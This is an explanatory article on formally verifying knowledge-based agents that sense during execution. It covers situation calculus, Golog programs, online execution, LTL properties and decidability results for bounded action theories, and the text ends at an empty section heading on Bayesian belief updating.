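# Verifying agents that learn new information during execution

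## What does it mean for an agent to learn while it acts?

Formal verification means proving, before a system runs, that every possible run meets a stated requirement. For an agent, a program that chooses actions in an environment, the proof has to cover the agent's choices, which depend on what it knows. Many agents learn, which here means that they acquire facts during a run. For example, a robot might look through a doorway, a booking program might get an answer from an airline, or a user might change an instruction halfway through.

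*Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance) gives the example of a travel planner that has to book a seat on a particular flight. The planner cannot know whether the flight has seats until it queries the airline's web service. Suppose we add a train ticket as a fallback. The program then asks the airline whether the flight has a seat, books the flight if it does, and buys the train ticket if it doesn't. A programmer can write this program and inspect both branches before it runs, but nobody can know in advance which sequence of actions it will perform, because that depends on the airline's answer.

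The program has different kinds of steps. *Semantic Web Services* (McIlraith, Son and Zeng, 2001) separates services that provide information, such as flight information, from those that change the world, such as flight booking. In the logic of action, asking the airline is called a sensing action, because its purpose is to tell the agent something about the world, while booking the flight is an ordinary action.

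### The situation calculus

The situation calculus is a language of predicate logic for describing worlds that change through actions. Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, traces it to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in the 1960s and to later refinements by Raymond Reiter. Its central notion is the situation, a record of all the actions performed so far. The initial situation, before any action, is called `S0`, and `do(a, s)` stands for the situation that results from performing action `a` in situation `s`. The situation after asking the airline and then booking is `do(book, do(ask, S0))`. Different sequences of actions always lead to different situations, even if the world looks the same after both, so the possible situations form a tree that branches at every choice of action.

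A fluent is a fact or quantity that can change as actions and events occur. The travel example needs two: `Seats(s)`, true when the airline has a seat for this traveller in situation `s`, and `Booked(s)`, true when the traveller holds a booking. A precondition axiom then fixes when an action is possible:

`Poss(book, s) ≡ Seats(s)`

The sign `≡` means "exactly when", so booking is possible in a situation exactly when there is a seat in that situation. Asking is always possible, and so is buying the train ticket.

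What actions change is the business of successor state axioms, one for each fluent. If the agent can also cancel a booking, the axiom for `Booked` is:

`Booked(do(a, s)) ≡ a = book ∨ (Booked(s) ∧ a ≠ cancel)`

In words, the traveller holds a booking after an action if the action was booking, or if the traveller already held one and the action was not cancelling. Axioms of this form are Reiter's answer to the frame problem. A list of effects (booking produces a booking, cancelling removes it) doesn't specify what happens to the booking when the agent buys a train ticket or asks about seats, so a modeller would have to add a separate axiom for every action that leaves the booking unchanged. The successor state axiom avoids this by covering every way the fluent can become true or false. If nobody else buys or returns tickets while the agent is at work, the axiom for `Seats` can be just `Seats(do(a,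 s)) ≡ Seats(s)`.

These axioms, together with a description of the initial situation and some general axioms about actions and situations, make up an action theory, usually written `D`. Hofmann points out two assumptions behind this form, and any proof about the agent depends on both. The first is that the precondition axioms cover everything that could make an action impossible. If the theory omits outages of the booking site, for example, a proof will not account for them. The second is that every change in a fluent comes from some action in the theory.

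Sensing needs one more predicate, `SF(a, s)`, which is true when performing action `a` in situation `s` returns 1. For the query to the airline, the axiom is `SF(ask, s) ≡ Seats(s)`. Ordinary actions always return 1, so their results carry no information. In *LTL Verification of Online Executions with Sensing in Bounded Situation Calculus*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues assume that a sensing action changes only what the agent knows. They split a real action that both senses and changes the world into a sensing action followed by an ordinary one.

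A history is the sequence of actions so far, together with their results. If the airline answers yes and the agent books, the history is `(ask, 1)·(book, 1)`. Every history `h` has a formula, `Sensed[h]`, that describes what must be true of the world given those results. After `(ask, 0)`, the formula amounts to `¬Seats(S0)`, meaning there was no seat at the start. `Sensed[h]` is exactly what the agent has learned, and the agent's knowledge base after `h` consists of `D` and `Sensed[h]`.

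An agent can learn more than a sensing result states, because it can combine the result with what it already knew. *On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog* (De Giacomo, Lesperance and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a passenger who must find a flight's gate at an airport with only two gates, A and B. A sensing action checks the departure screen and returns 1 exactly when the flight is at gate A. A result of 0 adds only the statement that the flight is not at gate A. Together with the axiom that there are no other gates, this implies that the flight is at gate B, so the passenger can walk there and board.

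### Entailment and consistency

The travel agent's initial theory doesn't determine whether the flight has a seat. Logicians make this precise with models. A model of a theory is one complete way things could be, with every fluent settled in every situation, that makes all the axioms true. The flight has a seat in some models of the travel theory but not in others. If the theory is correct, one of its models matches the real world, but the agent cannot tell which one before the airline answers.

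A theory entails a statement if the statement is true in every model of the theory, and is consistent with it if the statement is true in at least one. Before the query, the travel theory is consistent with both "the flight has a seat" and "the flight has no seat", but entails neither. It does entail "the flight has a seat or it has none", but that doesn't help with booking.

An agent knows a statement after a history `h` when `D` and `Sensed[h]` together entail it, a definition that doesn't rely on psychology. Learning a fact means ruling out models. An answer of yes rules out every model in which there is no seat, so `Seats(S0)`, which was only consistent before, is now entailed. If the traveller were considering ten flights and knew nothing about any of them, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of full and available flights, and each answer would halve the number.

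Some authors represent knowledge in the logical language itself. Hofmann describes this variant, which goes back to Robert Moore's work on possible worlds. A fluent `K` links the actual situation to every situation the agent considers possible, and a sensing action removes the links to those in which the sensor would have given a different result. The theory can then include statements about knowledge, including knowledge about knowledge. It can also distinguish knowing that something is the case from knowing what it is. An agent may know that some flight on Monday has a free seat, because every model contains one, but not know this of any particular flight, because the flight differs from model to model.

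Many practical systems do not distinguish what is false from what the agent does not know. They use the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats any statement it cannot derive as false. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues point out in *IndiGolog* that this assumes complete knowledge of the initial situation. If the travel agent's program tested for seats before asking, it could not derive that the flight has one, so it would treat the flight as full and buy the train ticket even if seats were available. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Hector Levesque proposed one remedy, which is to evaluate a test only after the agent has sensed enough to settle it. The agent can then remain ignorant about most of the world and still use the fast closed-world methods where its knowledge is complete.

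### Programs that leave choices open

An action theory describes what can happen, and a program specifies what the agent should do. In this tradition, the programs are usually written in Golog (short for "alGOl in LOGic") or one of its successors. Golog's basic instructions are the actions of an action theory. The programmer can specify some steps and leave others for the interpreter, the software that runs the program, to fill in by reasoning about preconditions and effects.

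Three constructs do most of the work. A sequence, `δ1; δ2`, runs one program after another. A test, `φ?`, lets execution continue only if the condition `φ` holds. A nondeterministic choice, `δ1 | δ2`, permits either program without settling which. The ordinary conditional follows from these, since "if `φ` then `δ1`, otherwise `δ2`" has the same effect as `[φ?; δ1] | [¬φ?; δ2]`. The travel program thus becomes:

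`ask; ([Seats?; book] | [¬Seats?; train])`

Golog also has a construct that picks an argument, such as a flight that satisfies the traveller's conditions, and one that repeats a program any number of times. A program can specify every step, or it can consist of "keep choosing some action until the goal holds", which is a full planning problem. Most programs lie in between, and the programmer decides how much searching the interpreter does.

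ConGolog adds concurrency with the construct `δ1 ‖ δ2`, which runs two programs by interleaving their steps. If a conditional's test and the action after it are separate steps, another process can make the condition false before the agent acts on it. ConGolog therefore has a conditional that evaluates the test and takes the first action of the chosen branch as one indivisible step.

The meaning of a ConGolog program is defined by two predicates. `Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′)` holds when one step of program `δ` in situation `s` can lead to situation `s′` with program `δ′` still to run. `Final(δ, s)` holds when `δ` may stop in `s`. Since both are part of the logic, questions about what a program can do can be expressed as questions about what a theory entails.

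### Offline and online execution

The first Golog interpreters worked offline. They reasoned with a fixed knowledge base and searched for a complete sequence of actions before performing any. Formally, an offline execution is a sequence of actions that the theory entails will take the program from `S0` to a legal end. This works well when the initial description is complete enough, and it keeps the agent from starting something it cannot finish.

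Suppose an agent runs a program with the basic pattern of the travel example, "sense `P`; if `P` do `A`, otherwise do `B`", and does not know at the start whether `P` holds. The sequence *sense, A* is a successful run in every model where `P` is true, and *sense, B* is one in every model where `P` is false. The theory therefore entails that a successful run exists, but there is no particular sequence that it entails is successful, because neither sequence is a run of the program in all models. The offline interpreter has to return a single sequence, so it has no correct output. More computing time would not help, because the missing fact has to come from the airline, and the interpreter must produce the whole plan before the agent can ask.

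In an online execution the agent chooses each step from what it knows at that point, and its knowledge base grows as it goes. The rule for a single action, as De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues give it in their work on verification, is that after history `h` the agent may perform action `a` only if

`D ∪ {Sensed[h]} ⊨ Poss(a, end[h])`

where `⊨` means "entails" and `end[h]` is the situation that the history has led to. The theory and the sensing results so far must together entail that the action is possible. Consistency is not enough: an action that merely might be possible is off limits, on the ground that its effects would be unpredictable if it turned out not to be. An agent with a program must in addition know that the program allows the step.

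Without the sensing step, the program "if `P` do `A`, otherwise do `B`" still has a successful run in each model, consisting of `A` alone or `B` alone. But under this rule the agent can take neither step, because `P` is true in some models and false in others, so the agent does not know which action the program allows. This holds even if both actions are always physically possible, as buying a train ticket is. *On Deliberation under Incomplete Information*, by De Giacomo, Lesperance and colleagues, gives the general condition for conditionals whose branches begin with different actions. The agent must know whether the test holds and how to carry out the branch that the test selects. With the sensing step restored, the agent learns whether `P` is true and can take exactly one branch.

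Banihashemi and colleagues model the same process slightly differently. They split sensing into a query, which the agent performs, and a report, which is an exogenous event, meaning one that the agent's program did not choose. The report "yes" can occur only if `P` holds, and the report "no" only if it does not. When a report occurs, the agent adds to its knowledge base that the report was possible, which entails the value of `P`. Under their rule for online steps, the agent's knowledge must entail that its own action is possible, but a report need only be consistent with that knowledge. Between the query and the report, both reports are consistent with what the agent knows, so it has to be ready for either.

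### The incremental interpreter

De Giacomo and Levesque built the online regime into an interpreter, from which the language IndiGolog ("incremental deterministic Golog") grew. In each cycle, the interpreter takes the remaining program and the history so far, and checks whether the theory and the sensing results entail that the program may stop, that it can advance without an action (by passing a test, for instance), or that a particular action is a legal next step. In the last case, the agent performs the action, the interpreter appends the action and its result to the history, and the cycle starts again. The interpreter can also append any exogenous event it detects in the meantime.

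The travel agent goes through the cycle four times. At the start, the theory entails that `ask` is a legal first step, since asking is always possible and both branches come after it. The agent asks. Suppose the airline answers yes. The knowledge base now entails `Seats(S0)` and, by the successor state axiom, that the seat is still there after the agent asks. In the second round, the program therefore passes the test `Seats?`, which needs no action. In the third, booking is possible and `book` is the next action. In the fourth, no program remains and the interpreter stops. If the airline had answered no, the program would have passed the test `¬Seats?` in the second round, and `train` would have been the next action in the third.

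Each round requires a proof, which can take a lot of computation when the agent has a long past. One method, regression, rewrites a question about the present as a question about the initial situation by unwinding the successor state axioms action by action. To find out whether the traveller has a booking after `ask` and `book`, the interpreter substitutes `book` for `a` in the axiom for `Booked`. The first alternative becomes `book = book`, so the answer is yes. After a million actions, the interpreter may have to unwind a million steps. The alternative is progression, which replaces the description of the initial situation with a description of the current one, so the agent no longer needs a record of its past actions. For some action theories, however, no description of the current situation in first-order logic (whose quantifiers range over objects and not over properties) captures everything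 that follows.

An interpreter that acts at once, looking only one step ahead, may pick a branch of a nondeterministic program that cannot be completed, and it may buy something it cannot return before it gets stuck. IndiGolog therefore lets the programmer mark parts of a program with a search operator. Inside a marked part, the interpreter takes a step only if the theory entails that the step can be extended to a complete execution. Outside marked parts, it chooses arbitrarily. The programmer can have the agent ask the airline first, then use the answer to plan the rest of the journey.

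The search operator in this form can let an agent start a program that it won't know how to finish. De Giacomo and colleagues showed this in their 2003 paper with the program `(a; if φ then b else c) | d`, where all four actions are always possible and the agent will not know after `a` whether `φ` holds. The agent can finish by doing `d`, but if it starts with `a`, it gets stuck because it can't tell whether to do `b` or `c` next. The operator allows either start, because in every model there is some way to finish after `a`, `b` in some models and `c` in the others. The agent therefore knows that there is a way to finish but not what it is, which is a practical case of the distinction between knowing that and knowing what.

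Their solution is to require that a program be epistemically feasible, which means that the agent always knows what step to take next towards completing it, given its initial knowledge and the sensor readings it receives along the way. The detailed program for the airport (go there, check the screen, then go to the flight's gate) meets this condition, but would not if the screen check were removed.

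### What changes during a run and what stays fixed

The program stays the same as the agent learns, and so do the precondition axioms, the successor state axioms and the axioms about what the sensors report. The history grows, and with it the set of facts that the agent can draw on. The travel agent that has heard "no" and the one that has heard "yes" run the same program under the same theory, but they act differently because their histories differ. Someone who knows the program, the theory and the history can work out what the agent may do next.

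Retraining an agent or rewriting its program differs from this kind of learning because it changes what the agent would do after the same history. In an agent built on a neural network, retraining changes the weights, the numbers set by training, whereas facts learned during execution enter through the input. When such an agent calls a flight-search tool and the reply enters its input, it has learned a fact in this sense, but its weights have not changed. If its developers later train it on a record of the conversation, they have made a new agent, and anything proved about the old one must be proved again. Keeping the agent fixed does not make a neural network's behaviour easy to predict, but it does mean that one can ask, in principle, how the agent would respond to every fact it might come across.

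### Safety, liveness and the temporal operators

Verifying an agent also requires a way to specify what its runs should be like. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to later points of a run, three of which recur throughout the field. "Always `φ`" holds at a point of a run if `φ` is true there and at every later point. "Eventually `φ`" holds if `φ` is true there or at some later point. "`φ` until `ψ`" holds if `ψ` is true there or at some later point and `φ` is true at every point before that one. The best-known system with these operators is linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats each run separately as a single sequence of states. The usual definitions, like those above, include the present state, but Hofmann uses a strict reading in which "always" and "eventually" concern only the states after it.

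A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates the property, some finite beginning of the run already does, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. For the travel agent, "always, if the traveller has a booking, the airline has a seat for them" is a safety property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite beginning of a run can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. "Eventually the traveller has a ticket, for the plane or the train" is a liveness property, so an agent that has been asking airlines for a month has not yet violated it. Adding a deadline makes this a safety property, because "the traveller has a ticket within three days" is permanently violated once the third day has passed without one.

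Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The agent does not pay until the airline has confirmed a seat" forbids early payment, which is a safety requirement. As defined above, "until" also requires the confirmation to arrive eventually. This is a liveness requirement, and the agent does not control whether it is met. A designer who wants only the prohibition has to use a weaker "until" that is also true if the confirmation never comes and the agent never pays.

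In online execution, the entailment rule guarantees some safety but not liveness. An agent that obeys the rule never attempts a booking unless it knows that there is a seat, whatever its program looks like, so it never attempts an impossible booking as long as the axioms and the airline's answers are true. The rule can also prevent liveness. Without its sensing step, the travel program performs no action at all, which breaks no prohibition but leaves the traveller without a ticket. Proving that the traveller always ends up with a ticket requires reasoning about knowledge as well as actions, because the proof must show that the agent will know its next step whether the answer is yes or no.

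## Can an agent be verified in advance when nobody knows what it will learn?

For the travel agent, that proof is short. The airline can give only two answers, the program has a branch for each, and a person can follow both branches to the end. Following branches by hand stops working when a program runs indefinitely or deals with objects that nobody can list in advance, such as all the parcels that will ever pass through a warehouse. A computer would then have to do the checking. A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives a correct yes or no answer to every case in finite time. Verifying Golog programs is undecidable in general, so researchers have looked for restrictions that make it decidable and still allow useful programs.

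### Golog programs without sensing

In *On the Decidability of Verifying LTL Properties of GOLOG Programs*, Zarrieß and Claßen (2014) studied programs that do no sensing, may run forever, and start in a world that the theory only partly describes. They proved that an algorithm can check LTL properties of these programs under three restrictions. First, all formulas must belong to a fragment of first-order logic that allows only two variables but includes counting, as in "at least three objects are on the table". Second, the program must not use the construct that picks an argument, so it contains only finitely many distinct actions, all on named objects. Third, actions must have local effects, meaning that they change facts only about objects named in the action itself or in the axioms. Painting a box meets this third restriction, but moving a suitcase does not if the move also changes the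 location of everything inside.

Under these restrictions only finitely many facts can ever change, so any sequence of actions produces one of finitely many sets of changes. The program might start in any of infinitely many worlds, but the algorithm can sort these worlds into finitely many classes. Two worlds belong to the same class if they agree on every relevant statement, both at the start and after every possible set of changes. For example, suppose the program removes block `b` from a table. In one world `b` is alone on the table, and in another there is a second block. "Something is on the table" is true in both worlds at the start, but after the removal it is true only in the second, so the two worlds belong to different classes. The algorithm needs to examine only one world from each class. This can still take very long, because Zarrieß and Claßen's upper bound on the running time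 is doubly exponential, even for a machine that can guess.

They also proved that dropping any one of the restrictions makes the problem undecidable again. A program that can pick arguments inside a loop can keep fetching new objects and use them as the squares of an unlimited tape. It can then simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, so a verifier for such programs would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Non-local effects allow a similar construction inside the successor state axioms. With full first-order logic, even a single test in the program can be undecidable. Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, reached the same conclusion about restrictions on the logic, the effects and the use of actions. However, Zarrieß and Claßen (2016), in *Decidable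 Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions*, showed that verification remains decidable with non-local effects in acyclic theories, where, roughly, the effects on different fluents do not depend on each other in a circle.

In the 2014 analysis, the state of the world determines the results of a program's tests, regardless of what the agent knows. If the travel program's query were removed, a verifier would correctly report that every run ends with a ticket, but an agent that has to know which branch applies would never start. A proof about an agent that learns therefore has to cover its online executions, in which the agent acts only on what it knows.

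### Where do the sensing results come from?

An online execution contains sensing results, and before the run there aren't any. In their work on online executions with sensing, De Giacomo and colleagues compare two ways of supplying them. Both extend a history `h` with an action `a` only if the agent knows after `h` that `a` is possible. They differ in the results `v` that may come back:

- In a model-based run, one model `M` of the theory stands in for the real world, and `v` is always the result that is correct in `M`.
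- In a consistency-based run, `v` can be any result for which `D ∪ {Sensed[h·(a, v)]}` is consistent.

Suppose an agent does not know whether a door is open but can sense it, and nobody moves the door. In a model where the door is open, sensing it returns 1 every time. In a consistency-based run, the first attempt may return either 1 or 0, but the second must return the same value, because a different one would contradict what the agent has already learned.

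The model-based definition is the right one because, if the theory is correct, the real world is one of the models and supplies all the results. But to apply it directly, a verifier would have to check every model, and there are usually infinitely many. The consistency-based definition requires only a consistency check at each step. It includes every real run, because any results a model produces are consistent with the theory. However, it may also include runs that no model produces.

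### The tree that never falls

De Giacomo and colleagues show this with a well-known example. An agent has to cut down a tree. It can chop, and it can look, which returns 1 if the tree is down and 0 if it is still standing. Both actions are always possible. The agent knows that some natural number of chops will bring the tree down, but it knows no upper limit. The fluent `RemainingChops(n, s)` is true if the tree needs `n` more chops in situation `s`. Each chop lowers `n` by one until it reaches 0, and looking leaves it unchanged. The sensing axiom is `SF(look, s) ≡ RemainingChops(0, s)`, and the initial description is just

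`∃n. RemainingChops(n, S0)`

where `n` ranges over the natural numbers. For every number `k`, there are models in which the tree needs exactly `k` chops. Let `Mk` be one of them.

Suppose the agent chops, looks, chops again, looks again and so on. In `M3` the looks return 0, 0, 1 and then 1 forever. In `M1000` there are 999 zeros before the first 1. In every model the tree comes down, and the agent finds out at its next look. So the liveness property "if the agent keeps chopping and looking, it eventually knows that the tree is down" is true of all model-based runs. (If the agent chopped without ever looking, the tree would still fall, but the agent would never know, because after any number of chops there are models in which the tree needs more.)

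With consistency-based results, the first look may return 0, because the tree may need two chops or more. This result rules out `M0` and `M1`. A second 0 rules out `M2`. After a hundred rounds with nothing but zeros, the agent has ruled out every model up to `M100`, but infinitely many are left, and in all of them except `M101` the next look returns 0 as well. There is no round at which 0 becomes inconsistent, so this definition admits the infinite run

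`(chop, 1)·(look, 0)·(chop, 1)·(look, 0)·…`

in which the tree stands forever. No model produces this run, because every `Mk` drops out at the `k`-th look at the latest. A verifier that relied on consistency would therefore report a violation that cannot happen.

Such an error can only be a false alarm. Every model-based run is also a consistency-based run, so a linear-time property that holds for every consistency-based run also holds for every run that could really occur. Safety properties do not produce false alarms, because a run that violates one does so within finitely many steps, and the two definitions agree on finite histories.

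The agreement holds because, if a finite history `h` is consistent with the theory, some model satisfies both `D` and `Sensed[h]`. `Sensed[h]` includes the results of all the earlier steps, so this one model would have produced the entire history. For the history with five zeros, `M6` is such a model. But an infinite run has no last step after which to choose the model. Each of its finite beginnings has a model, and in the tree example, longer beginnings need different ones.

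### Compactness

The compactness of first-order logic closes this gap. If every finite part of an infinite set of first-order sentences is consistent, so is the whole set. De Giacomo and colleagues use regression to turn each sensing result along a run into a first-order sentence about the initial situation. Any finite set of these sentences comes from a finite beginning of the run, which is consistent by assumption. If the initial description is also first-order, compactness provides a single model that satisfies all the sentences and produces the whole run. The two definitions then agree on infinite runs as well, so a verifier can use the simpler one.

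The theorem does not apply to the tree example because the example's initial description is not really first-order. A natural number is one that can be reached from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times, and no set of first-order sentences can express "finitely many". Expressing it requires second-order logic, which also quantifies over properties.

A first-order description does not guarantee that the tree falls. Suppose we replace the natural numbers with some first-order axioms about counting. By compactness, the theory then has an additional model in which the required number of chops is not 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, and the tree in this model never comes down. The two definitions now agree that the tree may stand forever, so the liveness property fails under both. To make the property provable, the designer has to supply a limit. If the initial description includes the fact that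 50 chops are always enough, a look that returns 0 after the fiftieth chop is inconsistent, and the tree falls in every run.

### Bounded action theories

Compactness makes the simpler definition correct but still leaves infinitely many histories to check, so De Giacomo and colleagues add a second condition, boundedness. An action theory is bounded if it entails that, in every situation the agent can reach, the number of true facts of each kind stays below a fixed limit.

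*Bounded situation calculus action theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse that has `k` storage places and a shipping dock. Each place holds at most one item, so there are never more than `k + 1` facts about where items are. Boundedness restricts only how many facts hold at any one moment. The number of items that pass through the warehouse over time is unlimited, and so is the number of possible situations.

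The same paper gives several ways to obtain a bounded theory. One is to block every action that would exceed the limit, as a phone stops taking photos when its memory is full. This can leave the agent stuck, so the theory should also contain actions that remove facts. Another is to ensure that no action adds more facts than it removes, as in a menu of favourite websites with a fixed number of positions, where a new address replaces an old one. A third is to use fading fluents, so that a fact loses strength with each action and disappears after a fixed number of actions unless something refreshes it. A robot, for example, forgets where an object is if it has not seen or moved the object for a while. This is often the natural choice for an agent that keeps learning, but the proof then applies only to an agent that actually forgets.

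A designer can also use an algorithm to check whether a theory is bounded, provided that the initial situation is bounded. The algorithm for checking temporal properties works only on bounded theories, so De Giacomo and colleagues apply it to a modified copy of the theory, in which all facts vanish and all actions become impossible as soon as the next step could exceed the limit. This copy is always bounded, so the algorithm can check whether it ever reaches that point. The original is bounded exactly if the copy never does. Whether an arbitrary first-order description of the initial situation is bounded is undecidable, but designers usually know this because they wrote the description.

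### From knowledge bases to a finite graph

Progression can require second-order logic in general, but De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2014) proved in *Progression and Verification of Situation Calculus Agents with Bounded Beliefs* that the progression of a bounded theory is always first-order. This is because a bounded initial description is equivalent to a finite list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative lists exactly which facts are true, although it may leave objects unnamed ("there is some item in the third storage place, and it is fragile"). Progressing the description through an ordinary action means updating each alternative separately.

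De Giacomo and colleagues' 2014 paper on progression did not include sensing. In their work on sensing, they extended the method by adding the sensing result to every alternative. This eliminates the alternatives that conflict with the result and leaves the existing facts in the others unchanged. The agent's knowledge base is therefore still a finite list of alternatives after any history.

Infinitely many knowledge bases are still possible because there are infinitely many names for objects. But if the theory and the property mention neither item 17 nor item 18, a knowledge base in which item 17 is on the dock differs only in the name from one in which item 18 is on the dock. De Giacomo and colleagues treat two knowledge bases as the same state if one can be turned into the other by a one-to-one renaming of objects that the theory and the property don't mention. With a fixed limit on the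 number of facts, only finitely many states remain.

Their algorithm builds a graph of these states, starting from the initial description. For each state, it tries each type of action on the objects that the theory or the current knowledge base mentions, plus a few fresh ones to represent all the others. If the agent knows that an action is possible, the algorithm progresses the knowledge base once for each consistent sensing result. If the outcome is equivalent to an existing state, the algorithm draws an arrow to that state. Otherwise, it adds a new one. It stops when the graph no longer changes.

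Suppose there are two doors, each open or closed, and an agent that can sense either one but starts out knowing nothing about them. The world has four possible states. The agent has 3 × 3 = 9 possible states of knowledge, because for each door it may know that the door is open, know that it is closed, or not know. Sensing one door takes the agent to one of the four states where it knows about only one door, and sensing the other then takes it to one of the four where it knows about both. Sensing a door again leaves its knowledge unchanged. The agent can sense the doors as often as it likes, so there are infinitely many histories, but the graph of knowledge states has only nine nodes.

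If an agent can sense `n` independent facts one at a time, there are 2ⁿ states of the world and 3ⁿ states of knowledge, because the agent may know that a fact is true, know that it is false, or not know. For 20 facts, there are about 1 million states of the world and about 3.5 billion states of knowledge. The number of states of knowledge can grow much faster if a sensor reports on several facts at once. For example, two doors that can each be open or closed give four possible worlds and, if sensed one at a time, nine states of knowledge. A sensor that reports only whether at least one door is open may leave the agent with three possible worlds, which none of the nine states describes. With suitable sensors, any of the 15 non-empty sets of the four worlds can become a state of knowledge. For five facts, there are over 4 billion such sets, compared with 3⁵ = 243 states of knowledge when facts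 are sensed one at a time.

### What the algorithm can check

Once the graph is finite, standard model checking applies. The verifier turns the negation of the property into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs violating the property, then searches the graph for a run that the automaton accepts. If there isn't one, the property is true of every online execution, whatever the agent learns. The main result of De Giacomo and colleagues is that, for bounded theories, verifying first-order LTL properties of online executions with sensing is decidable.

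One example is an agent that grabs sweets from a never-ending stream. It can taste a sweet to find out its flavour, store it in a bag of limited size, discard it, or eat it if it is cherry. The property to verify is that if the agent grabs new sweets forever, it also eats or discards sweets forever. Not knowing which flavours will come makes no difference, because the bag is limited.

The basic statements in these properties are about what the agent knows. `holds(φ)` is true at a point in a run if the agent's knowledge base entails `φ` at that point. A designer who wants a robot never to break a vase should therefore write "always `holds(¬Broken)`", which requires the robot to know at every point that the vase is intact. A robot that breaks the vase and never checks would still satisfy "always `¬holds(Broken)`".

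A property also cannot refer to the same unnamed object in different situations. "There is always some item on the dock" is allowed, but "every item that arrives will eventually leave" is not. De Giacomo and colleagues exclude such properties because they can make verification undecidable even in very simple cases. The designer can work around this by adding a fluent that stores one object and referring to whatever it contains. In *Verification and Monitoring for First-Order LTL with Persistence-Preserving Quantification*, Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues found a less restrictive rule for systems with a complete initial description. Verification remains decidable if a property refers to the same object in different situations only while that object stays in the system. Under this rule, a designer can require that every item stay in the warehouse until it is shipped, but cannot check whether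 an item that has left will ever return.

### Why branching-time properties are different

A branching-time property concerns the choices available at a point, for example "the agent can always still reach a state where it knows that the door is open", whereas an LTL property concerns single runs. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that their result does not apply to branching-time properties, because their theorem compares runs and not whole trees of runs.

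For example, sensing a door in the graph leads from the initial state either to "known to be open" or to "known to be closed", so the graph satisfies the property "the agent can come to know that the door is open". But in a world where the door is closed, the agent can never come to know that it is open. The two arrows come from different models, and no single model contains both. This doesn't affect LTL properties, because the verifier checks each run separately and it doesn't matter which model a run comes from. In the branching-time property, however, "can" implies that the agent chooses the sensing result, when the world determines it. A model checker could still evaluate the property on the finite graph, but the result would not hold in every world the agent might be in.

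The problem disappears without sensing. All models then have the same online executions, because there are no sensing results to tell them apart and the agent's knowledge alone determines which actions it may take. De Giacomo and colleagues could therefore prove decidability for the μ-calculus, a very expressive logic that covers both linear and branching-time properties, in their 2014 paper on progression. In their example, a factory has to ship an item that is either heavy or fragile, and the controlling agent does not know which. One robot can move heavy items and the other fragile ones. If the agent sends only one robot, it cannot ship the item, because it would not know whether the item had reached the dock. If it sends both in turn, exactly one succeeds, and the agent knows that the item is on the dock without finding out which kind it is. The algorithm can establish that such a plan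 exists.

Another approach keeps both sensing and branching-time properties by putting knowledge into the language. *Bounded Epistemic Situation Calculus Theories*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, uses the fluent `K` to represent what the agent considers possible. Each state in the paper's graph consists of the actual world and the agent's alternatives, so the actual world determines every sensing result. In the paper's example, a hunter looks for a monster in a dungeon of 8 × 8 squares. At first the monster may be on any of 63 squares, and the hunter can smell whether it is on a neighbouring square. An algorithm can check properties such as "as long as the monster is alive, it is possible for the hunter eventually to know that he has killed it".

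This approach requires a stronger kind of boundedness, which limits how many facts the agent considers possible, not just how many are true. Suppose a university will admit at most ten doctoral students, but the agent has no list of candidates. Every model then contains at most ten facts about who is admitted, which is enough for the other results. But the agent considers it possible that any of infinitely many people will be admitted, so the theory does not meet the stronger condition. If the initial knowledge does meet it and the axioms about the world preserve ordinary boundedness, the condition holds throughout the run. Learning cannot cause the agent to exceed the limit, because sensing only removes possibilities.

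The other drawback is that the properties concern offline executions. In the hunter's case, "it is possible" means that some sequence of actions leads from the actual situation to the outcome. The hunter may not know which sequence it is, so the proof does not show that he could carry it out. A designer needs the results about online executions to show that.

### Programs that sense

In all these results about bounded theories, the agent may choose any action it is allowed to take. The results do not cover verifying a particular Golog program, which would restrict the agent's choices further. In 2016, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi named verifying such programs as an important topic for later work.

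In *Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs over Description Logic Actions*, Zarrieß and Claßen consider an agent whose program can contain both physical and sensing actions, and whose tests refer explicitly to what the agent knows ("if you know that the valve is open, close it"). The agent's knowledge base is written in a description logic, one of a family of restricted logics for describing classes of objects and the relations between them. They prove that verification is undecidable in general, even with this restricted logic, but decidable for a smaller class of programs. For full Golog, verification is already undecidable without sensing, so it is also undecidable with sensing, because programs that never sense are a special case of programs that may.

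So far these are mathematical results with small examples worked through on paper. The proofs are constructive, and De Giacomo and colleagues call their graph-building algorithm practical, but in 2016 they still listed a verification tool for the situation calculus as future work. They mention CASLve, an existing environment for verifying ConGolog programs with several agents, but it relies on theorem proving in second-order logic, and the search for a proof may never end. Model checkers such as SPIN and MCMAS are more mature, but they need a finite system from the start. A designer who can list every relevant fact in advance could encode the agent's states of knowledge for such a tool, as with the nine states for the two doors, but the number of states grows quickly, reaching 3ⁿ for n facts.

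## What can be verified when the agent's sensors are unreliable?

The proofs about online executions assume that sensing results are correct, so the agent can rule out every model that conflicts with them. But real sensors sometimes give wrong results, and motors don't always move a robot as far as they should. An agent that rules out models after one wrong reading may rule out the true one. It is safer to treat a reading as evidence that makes some models more likely and others less likely.

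Belief programs are Golog programs for agents with unreliable sensors. Their tests refer to the agent's degrees of belief, so a program might contain "if you are at least 95% sure that the door is open, drive through". Belle and Levesque introduced them in *ALLEGRO* (2015), where they built and tested a version of Golog for robots with noisy sensors and motors. Daxin Liu and Gerhard Lakemeyer later asked whether belief programs can be verified before they run.

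### Degrees of belief and Bayesian updating

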